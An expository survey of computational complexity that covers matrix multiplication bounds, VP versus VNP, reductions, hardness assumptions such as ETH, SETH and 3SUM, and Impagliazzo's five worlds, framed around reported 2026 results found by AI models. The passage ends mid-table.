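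The best known exponent for matrix multiplication fell to 2.376 in 1990 and then barely moved, reaching 2.371177 in August 2026, according to the records Bill Gasarch lists in *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (Computational Complexity, 2026). *Matrix Multiplication*, an entry in a catalogue of open problems, reports that no lower bound above order n² was known at that point and that the standard conjecture was 2. It also mentions a theorem that broad generalizations of the usual technique could never get below about 2.3078. In October, OpenAI reached 2.25 over the complex numbers with a different approach, and a separate project extended this to every field, meaning every number system that allows division. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives an explicit version.

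On 24 November OpenAI proved that 2.25 is also the minimum, so ω is exactly 9/4. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) states that over any field, a circuit that adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplication or division gates. For two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices, which have 100 million entries each, that is at least 500 million gates, compared with the trillion multiplications the school method uses. The theorem's explicit constant makes it possible to calculate a bound for a specific matrix size, which few lower bounds of this kind allow.

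Many experts had expected 2. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident of it, though he never saw a strong argument either way. He had not expected any lower bound above 2 to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP.

A lower bound on ω must hold for every method of multiplying matrices, and Strassen's theory of the asymptotic spectrum gives a way to prove one. The theory describes a multiplication task as a tensor, a three-dimensional array of numbers, and studies certain measures of a tensor's size. Each measure equals r for a batch of r separate multiplications and never increases when linear substitutions turn one tensor into another. So if r multiplications are enough for a matrix product, every measure of that product is at most r. *The asymptotic spectrum of tensors is connected* (2026) explains that this turns ω from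 a minimum over methods into a maximum over measures. In principle, one measure with a large value on matrix products is therefore enough to prove a lower bound.

A result from the same week also settled the complexity of the discrete Fourier transform, which computes the strength of each of N frequencies from N samples of a signal. The fast Fourier transform has done this in order N log N steps since the 1960s. According to Aaronson, OpenAI proved that the minimum number of linear gates is N(log N)^(1/2), up to a change in the logarithm's exponent that vanishes as N grows. A linear gate multiplies two earlier values by fixed constants and adds the results. For 65,536 samples, log N is 16 and its square root is 4, so ignoring constants, the work per sample falls by a factor of four. Here too, OpenAI proved both the upper and the lower bound.

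### The permanent and the determinant

Both bounds above are for problems that can be solved in polynomial time. The arithmetic counterpart of P versus NP is about two formulas that look almost the same, the determinant and the permanent of a square matrix. Both use the products formed by choosing one entry from each row, with no two in the same column, and multiplying them together. The permanent is the sum of these products over all possible choices, and the determinant is the same sum with a minus sign on half of the products.

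For the matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. With rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the determinant is 4 − 6 = −2 and the permanent is 4 + 6 = 10.

A 30 × 30 matrix has about 2.7 × 10³² such products, far too many to add one at a time. The determinant has a shortcut, because subtracting a multiple of one row from another doesn't change it. If we subtract three times the top row from the bottom row in the example, the rows become (1, 2) and (0, −2), and the determinant is still −2. Repeating this step produces enough zeros to leave only one product, which takes about n³ operations in total. The shortcut doesn't work for the permanent, because the same step changes it from 10 to −2.

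If a matrix has a row for each worker and a column for each job, with a 1 where the worker can do the job and a 0 otherwise, its permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different job. Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that computing the permanent is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP.

In the same year Valiant defined the classes VP and VNP, which Lance Fortnow describes in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. VP contains the families of polynomials that arithmetic circuits of polynomial size can compute, provided that the number of variables and the degree also grow polynomially at most. The determinant is in VP, since there is an efficient way to compute it without division. VNP contains the sums of a polynomial in VP over all 0/1 settings of some extra variables, and there may be exponentially many such settings.

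We can write the 2 × 2 permanent, ad + bc, as a sum using just one extra variable e. The polynomial (1 − e)ad + e·bc equals ad when e = 0 and bc when e = 1, so adding the two values gives the permanent. For an n × n matrix, we can use one extra variable per entry to mark the chosen entries, and a factor that is zero unless each row and column has exactly one mark.

Valiant proved that, except in number systems where 1 + 1 = 0, the permanent is the hardest polynomial in VNP, in the sense that small circuits for it would give small circuits for all the others. VP = VNP therefore holds exactly when the permanent is in VP. When 1 + 1 = 0, a minus sign makes no difference, so the permanent equals the determinant, which has small circuits.

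### The proofs that VP ≠ VNP

Before November 2026, the strong bounds for the permanent all held only for circuits with further restrictions. Circuits with a fixed number of layers can't compute it in polynomial size. *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* (2026) derives this from lower bounds for multiplying long chains of matrices. For formulas, which are circuits that use each intermediate result only once, *A super-cubic lower bound for the formula size of the permanent* proves a bound of order n⁴/log n. The proof divides the matrix into about n²/log n small blocks and shows that the part of the formula handling each block must have order n² inputs.

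Another restricted method is to write the permanent of an n × n matrix as the determinant of another, usually larger, matrix. For n = 2 this only takes a change of sign, since the matrix with rows (a, −b) and (c, d) has determinant ad + bc. For n > 2 the new matrix must be larger than the original. The best lower bound on its size was quadratic in n until September 2026, when a manuscript proved a cubic one. A month later, *Cubic lower bounds for the permanent in odd characteristic, for Pfaffian representations* (2026) extended the cubic bound to further number systems.

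General circuits were much harder to bound. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had proved that circuits without division need order n² log log n gates. This is only slightly more than it takes to use each of the matrix's n² entries once. Even so, Aaronson wrote in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that this result excited him most from that batch.

On 23 November Anthropic released a proof that no polynomial number of gates is enough to compute the permanent, and OpenAI released its own proof within hours. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal research version of Claude found Anthropic's proof, and that the 70-page paper came with about 73,000 lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Anthropic proved that the permanent needs at least 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)) gates, where Ω stands for an unspecified constant factor. OpenAI's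 bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3.

Both of these eventually exceed every fixed power of n, but they do so very slowly. The table sets the unspecified constants to 1.

| Rows in the matrix | OpenAI's bound | Anthropic's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁸ = 256 | n^1.68 | n² |
| 2²⁷ ≈ 134 million | n^2.28 | n³ |
| 2⁶⁴ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | n^2.83 | n⁴ |
| 2¹²⁵ ≈ 4.3 × 10³⁷ | n^3.34 | n⁵ |

For a matrix with 256 rows, even the stronger bound only equals the number of entries. The best known methods take about 2ⁿ operations (Aaronson 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*), which is about 10⁷⁷ for 256 rows. The theorem proves that the permanent isn't in VP, but the number of operations needed to compute it could lie almost anywhere between these two figures.

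According to Fortnow's outline on the blog Computational Complexity, Anthropic's proof uses a variant of Strassen's asymptotic spectrum to divide the problem into two cases. It handles one with a rank argument and the other with an argument that ends in diagonalization. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of linearly independent rows it contains, and rank arguments generally show that a computation with limited resources can produce only low rank, while the target requires high rank.

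Aaronson thinks the two companies' techniques look similar, with a difficult step that compresses or shortens computations, followed by a diagonalization. Presumably the shortening makes up for the lack of time that stops diagonalization from separating P and NP directly. If small circuits for the permanent let us shorten other computations, a diagonalizing computation could work through many that were previously too long for it. Aaronson also expects the diagonalization to get the proofs past the "natural proofs" barrier, which blocks many other arguments about circuits.

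The bound also answers the question about determinants, because an m × m determinant has circuits of size polynomial in m, so m must also grow faster than any polynomial in n. Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni had built a long research programme on this question using algebraic geometry, but Anthropic's proof uses essentially no algebraic geometry.

### Why the arithmetic bounds don't carry over to Boolean circuits

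An arithmetic circuit has to produce the right polynomial whatever numbers we put in, as Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) points out, while an ordinary computer can manipulate strings of 0s and 1s in any way. For example, a Boolean circuit can compute x in place of x² because the two agree on 0 and 1, but an arithmetic circuit can't, because they are different polynomials.

Access to digits can reduce the number of multiplications needed. The product 34,012 × 21 = 714,252 contains both 34 × 21 = 714 and 12 × 21 = 252, so one long multiplication gives both products to anyone who can read off the digits. The long multiplication takes more bit operations than a short one, and it isn't obvious how much this trick can save overall. But a theorem about the number of multiplications in circuits without access to digits can't rule out a saving. On the blog Computational Complexity,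 Gasarch notes that there is no such lower bound for Boolean circuits, so an exponent of 2 remains possible there. He reports that informed people expect 2.25 to hold for them too.

Working with digits also helps a little with the permanent. Changing a minus sign to a plus never changes whether a sum of whole numbers is odd or even, so the permanent of a matrix of whole numbers is odd exactly when its determinant is. An ordinary computer can therefore find the last binary digit of the permanent in polynomial time. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding all of its digits, but VP ≠ VNP wouldn't rule one out.

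Even an exact Boolean counterpart of VP ≠ VNP would not be enough to prove P ≠ NP. Fortnow derives this counterpart on the Computational Complexity blog. Any circuit in VP can be rearranged to have only order (log n)² layers, so the corresponding Boolean claim is that polynomial-size circuits with that few layers can't count the solutions of NP problems. This is weaker than the claim that NP has no polynomial-size circuits, because it covers only shallow circuits and because counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists. VP ≠ VNP doesn't imply even this weaker claim.

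Fortnow gives a reason to suspect that arithmetic circuits are much weaker than Boolean ones. Deciding whether a two-layer Boolean circuit ever outputs 1 is already NP-complete. The arithmetic version is to decide whether a circuit in VP computes anything other than the zero polynomial, and a fast randomized test can do that. The test evaluates the circuit at random numbers from a large enough range, where a nonzero polynomial will very rarely give zero.

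There is a known implication, but it goes from Boolean lower bounds to arithmetic ones. Peter Bürgisser proved in 2000 that if VP = VNP over the complex numbers, then NP has polynomial-size circuits. His proof assumed the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that Anthropic proved earlier in November 2026. So if NP has no polynomial-size circuits, VP ≠ VNP had to be true, and the new proofs remove one way that could have failed.

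A fast method for computing permanents would imply P = NP, but nobody has proved the converse. Gil (2026) therefore goes too far in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)* by concluding that for P to equal NP, there must now be some trick for computing permanents with operations on bits. If P = NP, we could approximate the number of solutions to an NP problem in polynomial time, but counting them exactly, which the permanent requires, might still be hard.

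## How hardness is transferred from one problem to another

Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved that generalized chess is hard by translating into it a problem already known to be hard. Such a translation, called a reduction, from problem A to problem B turns a fast method for B into a fast method for A, so if A is hard, B must be hard too. Translating B into A instead, which is an easy mistake, only shows that B is no harder than A. Theorists also use reductions when they only believe that A is hard, and the result is then conditional.

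### From a formula to a network

3SAT is the problem of deciding whether true/false values can satisfy a list of clauses, each an "or" of three terms. A term is a variable or its negation. Independent Set is the problem of deciding whether a network has k points with no links between them. Any 3SAT formula can be turned into a network by drawing one point for each term in each clause.

| Clause | Its points |
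|---|---|
| x or y or z | x₁, y₁, z₁ |
| not x or not y or z | ¬x₂, ¬y₂, z₂ |
| not x or y or not z | ¬x₃, y₃, ¬z₃ |

We link the three points of each clause to each other, which takes nine links. We then link each point to every point that contradicts it, which adds six more: x₁ to ¬x₂ and ¬x₃, ¬y₂ to y₁ and y₃, and ¬z₃ to z₁ and z₂. Since there are three clauses, we ask whether the network has three points with no links between them.

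Suppose some values satisfy the formula, for example x, y and z all true. Each clause then contains at least one true term, so we can pick one true term from each, such as x₁, z₂ and y₃. These points come from different clauses, and two true terms can't contradict each other, so none of the points are linked.

Now suppose we have three points with no links between them, such as y₁, ¬x₂ and ¬x₃. They come from three different clauses, because points in the same clause are linked to each other. They don't contradict each other, so we can make all three terms true by setting y to true and x to false. This satisfies every clause, whatever value z has.

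So the two answers always match, including when the answer is no. For example, the clauses "x or x or x" and "not x or not x or not x" can't both be true, and the six points in their network all link to each other, so no two are independent. A formula with m clauses gives 3m points, and comparing every pair takes on the order of m² steps. A polynomial-time algorithm for Independent Set would therefore give one for 3SAT.

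Two further reductions are even shorter. If we remove every link and add a link wherever there was none, independent sets become cliques, so Clique is also at least as hard as 3SAT. The points outside an independent set form a vertex cover, because no link has both ends in the independent set. Our network of nine points has three independent points exactly when six points can cover all its links.

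This last reduction preserves exact answers but not approximate ones. In a network of 100 points whose smallest vertex cover has 50, a method that picks at most twice as many points as necessary might pick all 100. That would leave an empty independent set, although the largest has 50 points.

### The Cook–Levin theorem

In *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* (1971), Cook proved that every problem in NP reduces to a question about logical formulas. Leonid Levin independently found a similar result. The modern form of the theorem is that every problem in NP reduces to 3SAT in polynomial time.

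The proof turns the run of a computer into a formula. Every problem in NP has a checker that reads an instance and a proposed proof, then accepts or rejects within a polynomial number of steps, T. If the checker is a Turing machine, it can reach only about T cells of its tape, so a table with one row per step and one column per cell records everything it does. We introduce a true/false variable for each possible content of each entry, for example "after step 5, cell 8 holds a 1".

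We then write clauses requiring that every entry has exactly one content, that the first row contains the instance, that each row follows from the one above by the machine's rules, and that the machine accepts. We leave the variables for the proposed proof free. A satisfying assignment therefore describes a proof and a run in which the machine accepts it, so the formula is satisfiable exactly when the instance has a valid proof.

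The formula stays short because a Turing machine moves only one cell at a time. Each entry depends on three entries in the row above, so a fixed number of clauses can check it. A run of 1,000 steps gives about a million entries, each with its own small group of clauses. Finally, we use new variables to split long clauses into clauses of three terms. For example, "a or b or c or d" becomes "a or b or e" together with "not e or c or d".

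A reduction from one unsolved problem to another shows only that the second is at least as hard as the first, and both could be easy. The Cook–Levin theorem shows that every problem in NP, including those nobody has thought of yet, reduces to satisfiability. To prove a new problem NP-complete, one then only has to show that it is in NP and reduce a known NP-complete problem to it. Fortnow and Gasarch count tens of thousands of NP-complete problems. They include questions about schedules, maps and Super Mario Brothers, so people in many fields have in effect spent decades looking for the same algorithm.

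There is no such theorem for the 3SUM problem, which asks whether three numbers on a list add up to zero. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch counts only about 15 to 20 problems equivalent to 3SUM. A faster algorithm for 3SUM would speed up those problems, which would be far less surprising than a fast algorithm for everything in NP. He finds this kind of consequence more convincing evidence of hardness than many people's failure to find an algorithm, though he accepts that it isn't a proof. For 3SAT, the consequence is evidence against a fast algorithm only if we already doubt that all of NP is easy.

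The theorem also supports only claims about polynomial time. If translating a problem into 3SAT turns an instance of size n into a formula with n² variables, a 3SAT algorithm that takes 2^√v steps on v variables would take 2ⁿ steps on that formula. Such an algorithm would be a huge improvement for 3SAT but might not help with the other problem at all.

### The main hardness assumptions

P ≠ NP separates only polynomial time from everything slower, so theorists have made more precise assumptions to get more precise lower bounds. In the table, kSAT is the version of 3SAT with k terms in each clause.

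| Assumption | Exact claim | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | No algorithm solves 3SAT in polynomial time. | open |
| Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH) | For every ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3SAT with n variables in order 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps. | open |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) | For some c > 0, no algorithm solves 3SAT with n variables in order 2^(cn) steps. | refuted |
| Strong ETH (SETH) | For every ε > 0 there is a k such that no algorithm solves kSAT with n variables in 2^((1−ε)n) steps. | refuted |
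| 3SUM hypothesis | For every ε > 0, no algorithm decides in order n^(2−ε) steps whether three of n whole numbers add up to zero. | refuted |
| APSP hypothesis | For every ε > 0, no algorithm finds the cheapest routes between all pairs of n points in order n^(3−ε) steps. | refuted |
| Unique Games Conjecture | For every ε and δ between 0 and 1/2, there is a number of labels for which it is NP-hard to tell unique games where some labelling satisfies at least 1 − ε of the links from those where none satisfies more than δ. | proved |
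| One-way functions exist | Some function f is computable in polynomial time, but no polynomial-time algorithm that receives f(x) for a random x has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that f maps to the same output. | open |

The first four assumptions form a chain in which SETH implies ETH, ETH implies SH, and SH implies P ≠ NP. Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt stated SH in 1990 in terms of the length of the formula. The table uses a reformulation, which Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) proved equivalent in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*.

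The assumption that **P ≠ NP** can also rule out good approximations, if a reduction creates a gap. Suppose a reduction turns satisfiable formulas into networks with a vertex cover of at most A points, and all other formulas into networks that need at least B. A method that always came within a factor smaller than B/A of the minimum would tell the two kinds apart and so solve 3SAT. Computational Complexity's *Demaine-Gasarch-Hajiaghayi have written a book* (2026) gives an example for networks in which every point has at most three links. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for vertex cover on these networks achieves any fixed factor below 145/144.

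Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that if the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) were true, no algorithm could find k mutual friends among n Facebook users in f(k) × n^(o(k)) steps for any computable function f. Here o(k) stands for anything that grows more slowly than k. Trying every group of k users, which takes order nᵏ steps, would then be essentially the best method.

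The lower bound that ETH gives for a problem depends on how much the reduction enlarges the instance. Our network for Independent Set has three points per clause, but ETH is stated in terms of the number of variables, n, and a formula can have far more clauses than variables. The sparsification lemma solves this problem by replacing the formula, for any small η > 0, with at most 2^(ηn) formulas that each have a number of clauses proportional to n. The original formula is satisfiable exactly when at least one of these is. If ETH is true, Independent Set therefore takes exponential time in the number of points.

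Other reductions weaken the lower bound more. One example is the problem of finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once, when the network can be drawn without crossing links. The known reduction squares the size, so it can turn a formula of size 100 into a network of 10,000 points. For a network of n points, the exponent in the lower bound therefore shrinks to the order of √n. Brunner and colleagues show that the same calculation works with SH, except that the exponent loses an arbitrarily small extra power.

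We can also use the sparsification lemma to show that SETH implies ETH. If ETH is false, we can solve 3SAT in 2^(cn) steps for every c > 0. To solve any kSAT formula, we sparsify it and split its clauses into clauses of three terms, which multiplies the number of variables by some constant D. The total time is then about 2^((η+cD)n). We can make η and c as small as we like, so for every k this is far below 2ⁿ, and SETH is false too.

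Researchers used SETH mainly for problems that are already in P. In the orthogonal vectors problem, we have two lists of N vectors with entries 0 and 1, and we look for one vector from each list such that no position has a 1 in both. Checking every pair takes N² comparisons. To reduce kSAT to this problem, we split the n variables into two halves and list all 2^(n/2) settings of each half. Each setting becomes a vector with one entry per clause, which is 0 if the setting already satisfies the clause and 1 otherwise. Two vectors, one from each list, are orthogonal exactly when their settings together satisfy every clause.

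Since N = 2^(n/2), an algorithm that took N^1.9 steps would solve kSAT in about 2^(0.95n) steps for every k, which SETH rules out. The reduction takes about 2^(n/2) steps, which is too slow for a theorem about polynomial time but fast enough here.

Another short reduction goes from 3SUM to deciding whether three of n points in the plane lie on a line. Assuming that no number occurs twice, we replace each number a with the point (a, a³). Three such points lie on a line exactly when their numbers add up to zero. For example, 1, 2 and −3 give the points (1, 1), (2, 8) and (−3, −27), which all lie on a line of slope 7. If the 3SUM hypothesis is true, then looking for three points on a line also takes roughly quadratic time.

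Researchers used the APSP hypothesis, named after the all-pairs shortest paths problem, in a similar way for cubic time. In 2010 Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Ryan Williams proved that, if the hypothesis is true, it takes roughly cubic time to find three points in a graph whose connecting edges have a negative total weight.

Both hypotheses are about problems in P, and nobody has shown that either implies P ≠ NP or follows from it. While both remained unrefuted, nobody derived either from the other or from SETH.

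**The Unique Games Conjecture.** In a unique game, we give each point of a network one of a fixed number of labels. Each link has a rule that pairs the labels at one end with those at the other, so the label of one point determines what the other should be. If some labelling satisfies every link, we can easily find one by trying each label for one point and following the rules to all the others. This method can fail when even the best labelling violates a few links, because a single violated link can make every later label wrong.

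The conjecture is that certain reductions from 3SAT exist, so by itself it doesn't imply P ≠ NP. It would be trivially true if P = NP, but if P ≠ NP, it implies that many approximation algorithms are the best possible, such as the simple method for vertex cover that picks at most twice as many points as necessary. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that for many other problems, under the conjecture, it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than semidefinite programming, a standard tool for approximation. According to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), OpenAI found the required reductions and also proved the vertex cover result directly, so these theorems now depend only on P ≠ NP.

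### Why P ≠ NP is not enough for cryptography

The usual candidate for a one-way function is multiplication of two large primes. Multiplying them is fast, but nobody knows a fast way to recover them from their product on an ordinary computer. If one-way functions exist, then P ≠ NP. Anyone can quickly check whether an input x produces a given output by computing f(x), so if P = NP, we could also find such an x in polynomial time. Almost all ordinary cryptography requires one-way functions, as *Quantum Pessiland* (2026) notes. They are also enough for much of it, including digital signatures and pseudorandom generators, whose output no fast algorithm can tell from random bits.

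Nobody has proved that P ≠ NP implies that one-way functions exist. Impagliazzo's *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995) describes the gap between the two using five possible worlds, any of which could be ours.

| World | Some NP problems hard in the worst case | Some hard on average | One-way functions | Public-key cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | no | no | no | no |
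| Heuristica | yes | no | no | no |
| Pessiland | yes | yes | no | no |
| Minicrypt | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Cryptomania | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Russell Impagliazzo illustrated his five possible worlds of computational complexity with a schoolteacher, Professor Grouse, who wants to embarrass the young Gauss by setting a problem that Gauss can't solve. Grouse must be able to show the class the answer afterwards.

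In Algorithmica, where P = NP, Grouse cannot stump Gauss, because Gauss can find any answer that Grouse can check. Computers could also find a proof of any theorem in time roughly proportional to the proof's length, and every code would be breakable.

In Heuristica, hard problems exist but are hard to find. Grouse might need a week to find a problem that takes Gauss more than a day to solve. Impagliazzo pointed out that this world could still differ from Algorithmica in practice, because solving one problem often leads to another. If solving a problem takes twice as long as coming up with it, each new problem triples the total time, and ten in a row multiply it by about 59,000.

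In Pessiland, Grouse can easily produce problems that are too hard for Gauss, but Grouse can't solve them either. Any process that turned random bits into a hard problem and its solution would give a one-way function, since anyone who could recover the bits from the problem would also have the solution, and Pessiland has no one-way functions. Impagliazzo called Pessiland the worst of all possible worlds because it has hard problems but no cryptography.

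In Minicrypt, Grouse finally wins by picking a random x, computing f(x) and asking for an input that gives this output. People who already share a small secret can communicate privately, but strangers can't establish a secret over a public channel, as they can in Cryptomania. Impagliazzo thought Cryptomania was the closest to our world as far as anyone knew, but he warned that public-key cryptography rested only on about twenty years of failure to find fast methods for a couple of problems in number theory.

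A proof of P ≠ NP would rule out only Algorithmica. Success with NP-complete problems in practice does not show that we live in Heuristica. Heuristica requires every NP problem to be easy on average under every distribution that an efficient program can generate, and that would include breaking ciphers, as Computational Complexity's *rethinking hueristica* (2024) points out.

Ordinary reductions don't establish average-case hardness because they may translate typical instances into very unusual ones. The networks we built from 3SAT formulas consist of linked triangles with a few extra links, and a random network almost never looks like this. An algorithm could fail on all of these networks and still solve Independent Set on nearly every random network. A reduction between average-case problems therefore must also not produce any instance much more often than that instance occurs in the target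 distribution, a condition Bogdanov and Trevisan describe.

Levin used this kind of reduction to prove an average-case counterpart of the Cook–Levin theorem. His result concerns the rather artificial problem of deciding whether a given checker accepts some proof within a given time. If this problem is easy on random inputs, then every problem in NP is easy on average under every distribution whose probabilities an algorithm can compute in polynomial time. Impagliazzo and Levin later extended this to every distribution that an efficient program can generate. But both results start from average-case hardness, so they can't supply the missing step from worst-case to average-case hardness.

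*The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviews others' progress on that step. If NP problems are hard even for randomized algorithms, then for each algorithm there is an efficiently generated distribution on which it often fails. This doesn't rule out Heuristica, because each algorithm may need a different distribution, whereas a cipher's keys must come from a single distribution that is hard for every algorithm. The paper also covers Shuichi Hirahara's result that if every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a class that contains NP, is easy on average, then every problem in it has a worst-case algorithm that takes 2^(O(n/log n)) steps. That is still much slower than polynomial time, so this result doesn't rule out Heuristica either.

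### What a conditional theorem establishes

A conditional theorem proves an implication. For example, the proof that a fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors would give one for kSAT doesn't depend on SETH. The conclusion that orthogonal vectors has no such algorithm does depend on SETH, and the theorem gives no more reason to believe it than there is to believe SETH. Stronger assumptions give more precise lower bounds, but they are more likely to be false.

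A fast algorithm for the target problem would refute the assumption, which people may have spent decades failing to do by working on the original problem. Repeated failure to find such an algorithm is further evidence for the assumption, though weak evidence, as the history of multiplication shows.

People outside the field often mistake a conditional hardness result for an unconditional one. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-letter changes that turn one string into another, and a well-known theorem shows that an algorithm computing it in substantially less than quadratic time would refute SETH. In 2016 the computer scientist Moshe Vardi complained that the press had reported this theorem as proof that a faster algorithm is impossible. Fortnow replied in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) that theorists rely on such assumptions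 because they lack the tools to prove strong unconditional lower bounds. He agreed that nobody could be completely confident in SETH, but thought that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove it in the near future.

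## What happens when a hardness assumption fails

In October 2026, AI models refuted four of the most widely used hardness assumptions (ETH, SETH and the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses) and proved a fifth, the Unique Games Conjecture. Hundreds of conditional results relied on one of the four refuted assumptions, and many of them no longer give any reason to think a problem is hard.

### The new algorithms

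Anthropic's model Claude found the algorithms for 3SUM and APSP. An employee had asked an internal research version to check and improve some cryptographic constructions that assumed a related problem about weighted networks is hard on average. Claude instead found a fast algorithm for that problem, first for typical instances and then for all of them, after producing 16 million tokens (word fragments) with no human input. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) simplifies the algorithm and derives its consequences. 3SUM now takes order n^1.9992 steps and APSP order n^2.9995, while the hypotheses had ruled out any fixed exponent below 2 for 3SUM and below 3 for APSP.

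On 26 October OpenAI announced an algorithm that counts the satisfying assignments of a kSAT formula, for every fixed k, in about 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)) steps. Anthropic released its own within days. As n grows, log log n/√log n shrinks towards zero, so for every c > 0 the exponent eventually falls below cn. This refutes both ETH and SETH, since SETH implies ETH.

Another hardness assumption failed in November. The kSUM problem is to decide whether k of n numbers add up to zero. Theorists had conjectured that the lowest possible exponent of n in the running time is k/2, rounded up. Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) refuted this for every odd k in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*. For 5SUM, for example, they found a randomized algorithm with an exponent slightly below 3. The conjecture is still open for even k.

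### How to find three numbers without trying every pair

Chan and colleagues also found a much simpler algorithm for 3SUM, here the problem of finding a number on one list and a number on a second whose sum is on a third. This version is equivalent to the usual one.

Adding 5 and 10 in binary needs no carrying, because 0101 and 1010 have no 1 in the same position. Their sum, 1111, has a 1 wherever either number does. We can write each number as the set of positions of its 1s, counting from the right, so 5 is {1, 3}, 10 is {2, 4} and 15 is {1, 2, 3, 4}. When there is no carrying, finding a in one list and b in another that add up to c therefore means splitting the set for c into one set from each list.

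We can count these splits without trying any pairs. Let F(S) be the number of sets on the first list that lie inside a set S, and let G(S) be the same for the second list. Then F(S) × G(S) pairs lie entirely inside S. To count the pairs that together cover {1, 2}, we take the pairs inside {1, 2}, subtract those inside {1} and those inside {2}, and add back those inside the empty set, which we subtracted twice. For a larger set, we sum over all its subsets in the same way, with alternating signs. The algorithm uses only sets of t positions from the first two lists and sets of 2t positions from the third, so two sets that together cover a set from the third list can't overlap.

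A set of 20 positions has 1,048,576 subsets, so doing this separately for every c would take too long. But the sets for different values of c share many of their smaller subsets. The algorithm processes all the smaller subsets once and stores the results in a table that it can use for every c. For each c, it then only has to go through the subsets that contain almost all of the positions for that c. A 20-element set has only 211 subsets with 18 or more elements.

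Most pairs of numbers need carrying, so the algorithm first scrambles the numbers. It multiplies them all by the same random factor, adds random offsets and takes remainders modulo a random prime, in a way that preserves true sums. It repeats this with new random choices until every true sum has very probably avoided carrying at least once. Scrambling can also make a false sum look true, so the algorithm adds up (a + b − c)² over all the pairs it has matched with c, again without listing them, and accepts the match only if the total is zero.

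Claude's original algorithm also skips unneeded work. It multiplies a matrix with N rows and D columns by one with D rows and N columns, where D is much smaller than N and only N²/√D of the N² entries in the product are needed. Calculating those entries one at a time takes about N²√D steps, and calculating the whole product takes about N². Don Coppersmith's 1982 method finds the whole product through a branching tree of smaller multiplications. Claude's algorithm follows only the branches that affect the entries it needs, which takes about N²/D^0.063 steps. Both 3SUM and APSP reduce to this matrix problem.

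### How to count solutions by changing the formula

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) uses a small example to explain one of the two 3SAT methods in OpenAI's paper. Five of the eight assignments to x, y and z satisfy both "x or y" and "y or z", but we can't get this number by counting each clause's solutions separately and multiplying, because the clauses share y.

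We write 1 for true and 0 for false, so "y or z" has the score 1 − (1 − y)(1 − z). If we multiply the scores of the two clauses and add up the results over all eight assignments, we get 5. We then replace y in the second clause with (1 − T)y + Tz, where T is a number we choose, and the total becomes 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second clause is "z or z", so the formula splits into two independent parts. The part with x and y has three solutions and the part with z has one, so the total is 3 × 1 = 3. Since the total is linear in T, its value of 3 and its slope of −2 at T = 1 determine its value at T = 0, which is the number of solutions of the original formula.

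For a large formula, the total is a higher-degree polynomial in T. The algorithm computes the polynomial's value and rates of change at several values of T where the formula almost splits into small groups of variables, then uses them to reconstruct the value at T = 0. The difficult part is choosing replacements that keep the groups small without making the rates of change take too long to compute. The paper takes about sixty pages to do this, but simpler proofs soon followed. John D. Cook reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had posted a self-contained 18-page proof by the end of November.

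### How small the gains are

The new exponent for 3SUM reduces the number of steps by a factor of n^0.0008. If we ignore constant factors, halving the time requires n^0.0008 = 2, so n must be 2^1250, a number with 377 digits. For a list of a billion numbers, the saving is less than 2 percent, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams say the constant factors are enormous. For APSP, halving the time requires a network of 2^2000 points.

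The savings in the exponents are tiny partly because the algorithms use old reductions. Both 3SUM and APSP reduce to finding a triangle in a weighted graph whose three edge weights add up to zero, and the new algorithm takes 0.0017 off the exponent for that problem. The reduction from 3SUM keeps only half of this saving, and the one from APSP keeps only a third. Their designers wanted to prove hardness, so they only needed some saving to remain.

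The 3SAT algorithms need even larger inputs before they are worth using. OpenAI's paper doesn't give the constant hidden in the O of its running time, so Dias and Lima tried different values. With a constant of 2, the bound beats trying every assignment only for formulas with more than about 10³² variables, and with a constant of 10, the threshold rises to about 10³⁵¹⁷. They then worked out the constants in the proof of OpenAI's other method. Majdoddin (2026) improved Anthropic's method in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, then made a stricter comparison, with the best known algorithms.

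| Bound and type of formula | Compared with | Size at which the bound wins |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, if the hidden constant is 3 | trying every assignment | 10¹²⁶ variables |
| OpenAI's, with the proof's own constants and a limited number of clauses per variable | trying every assignment | more than 2^(10⁹) variables and clauses together |
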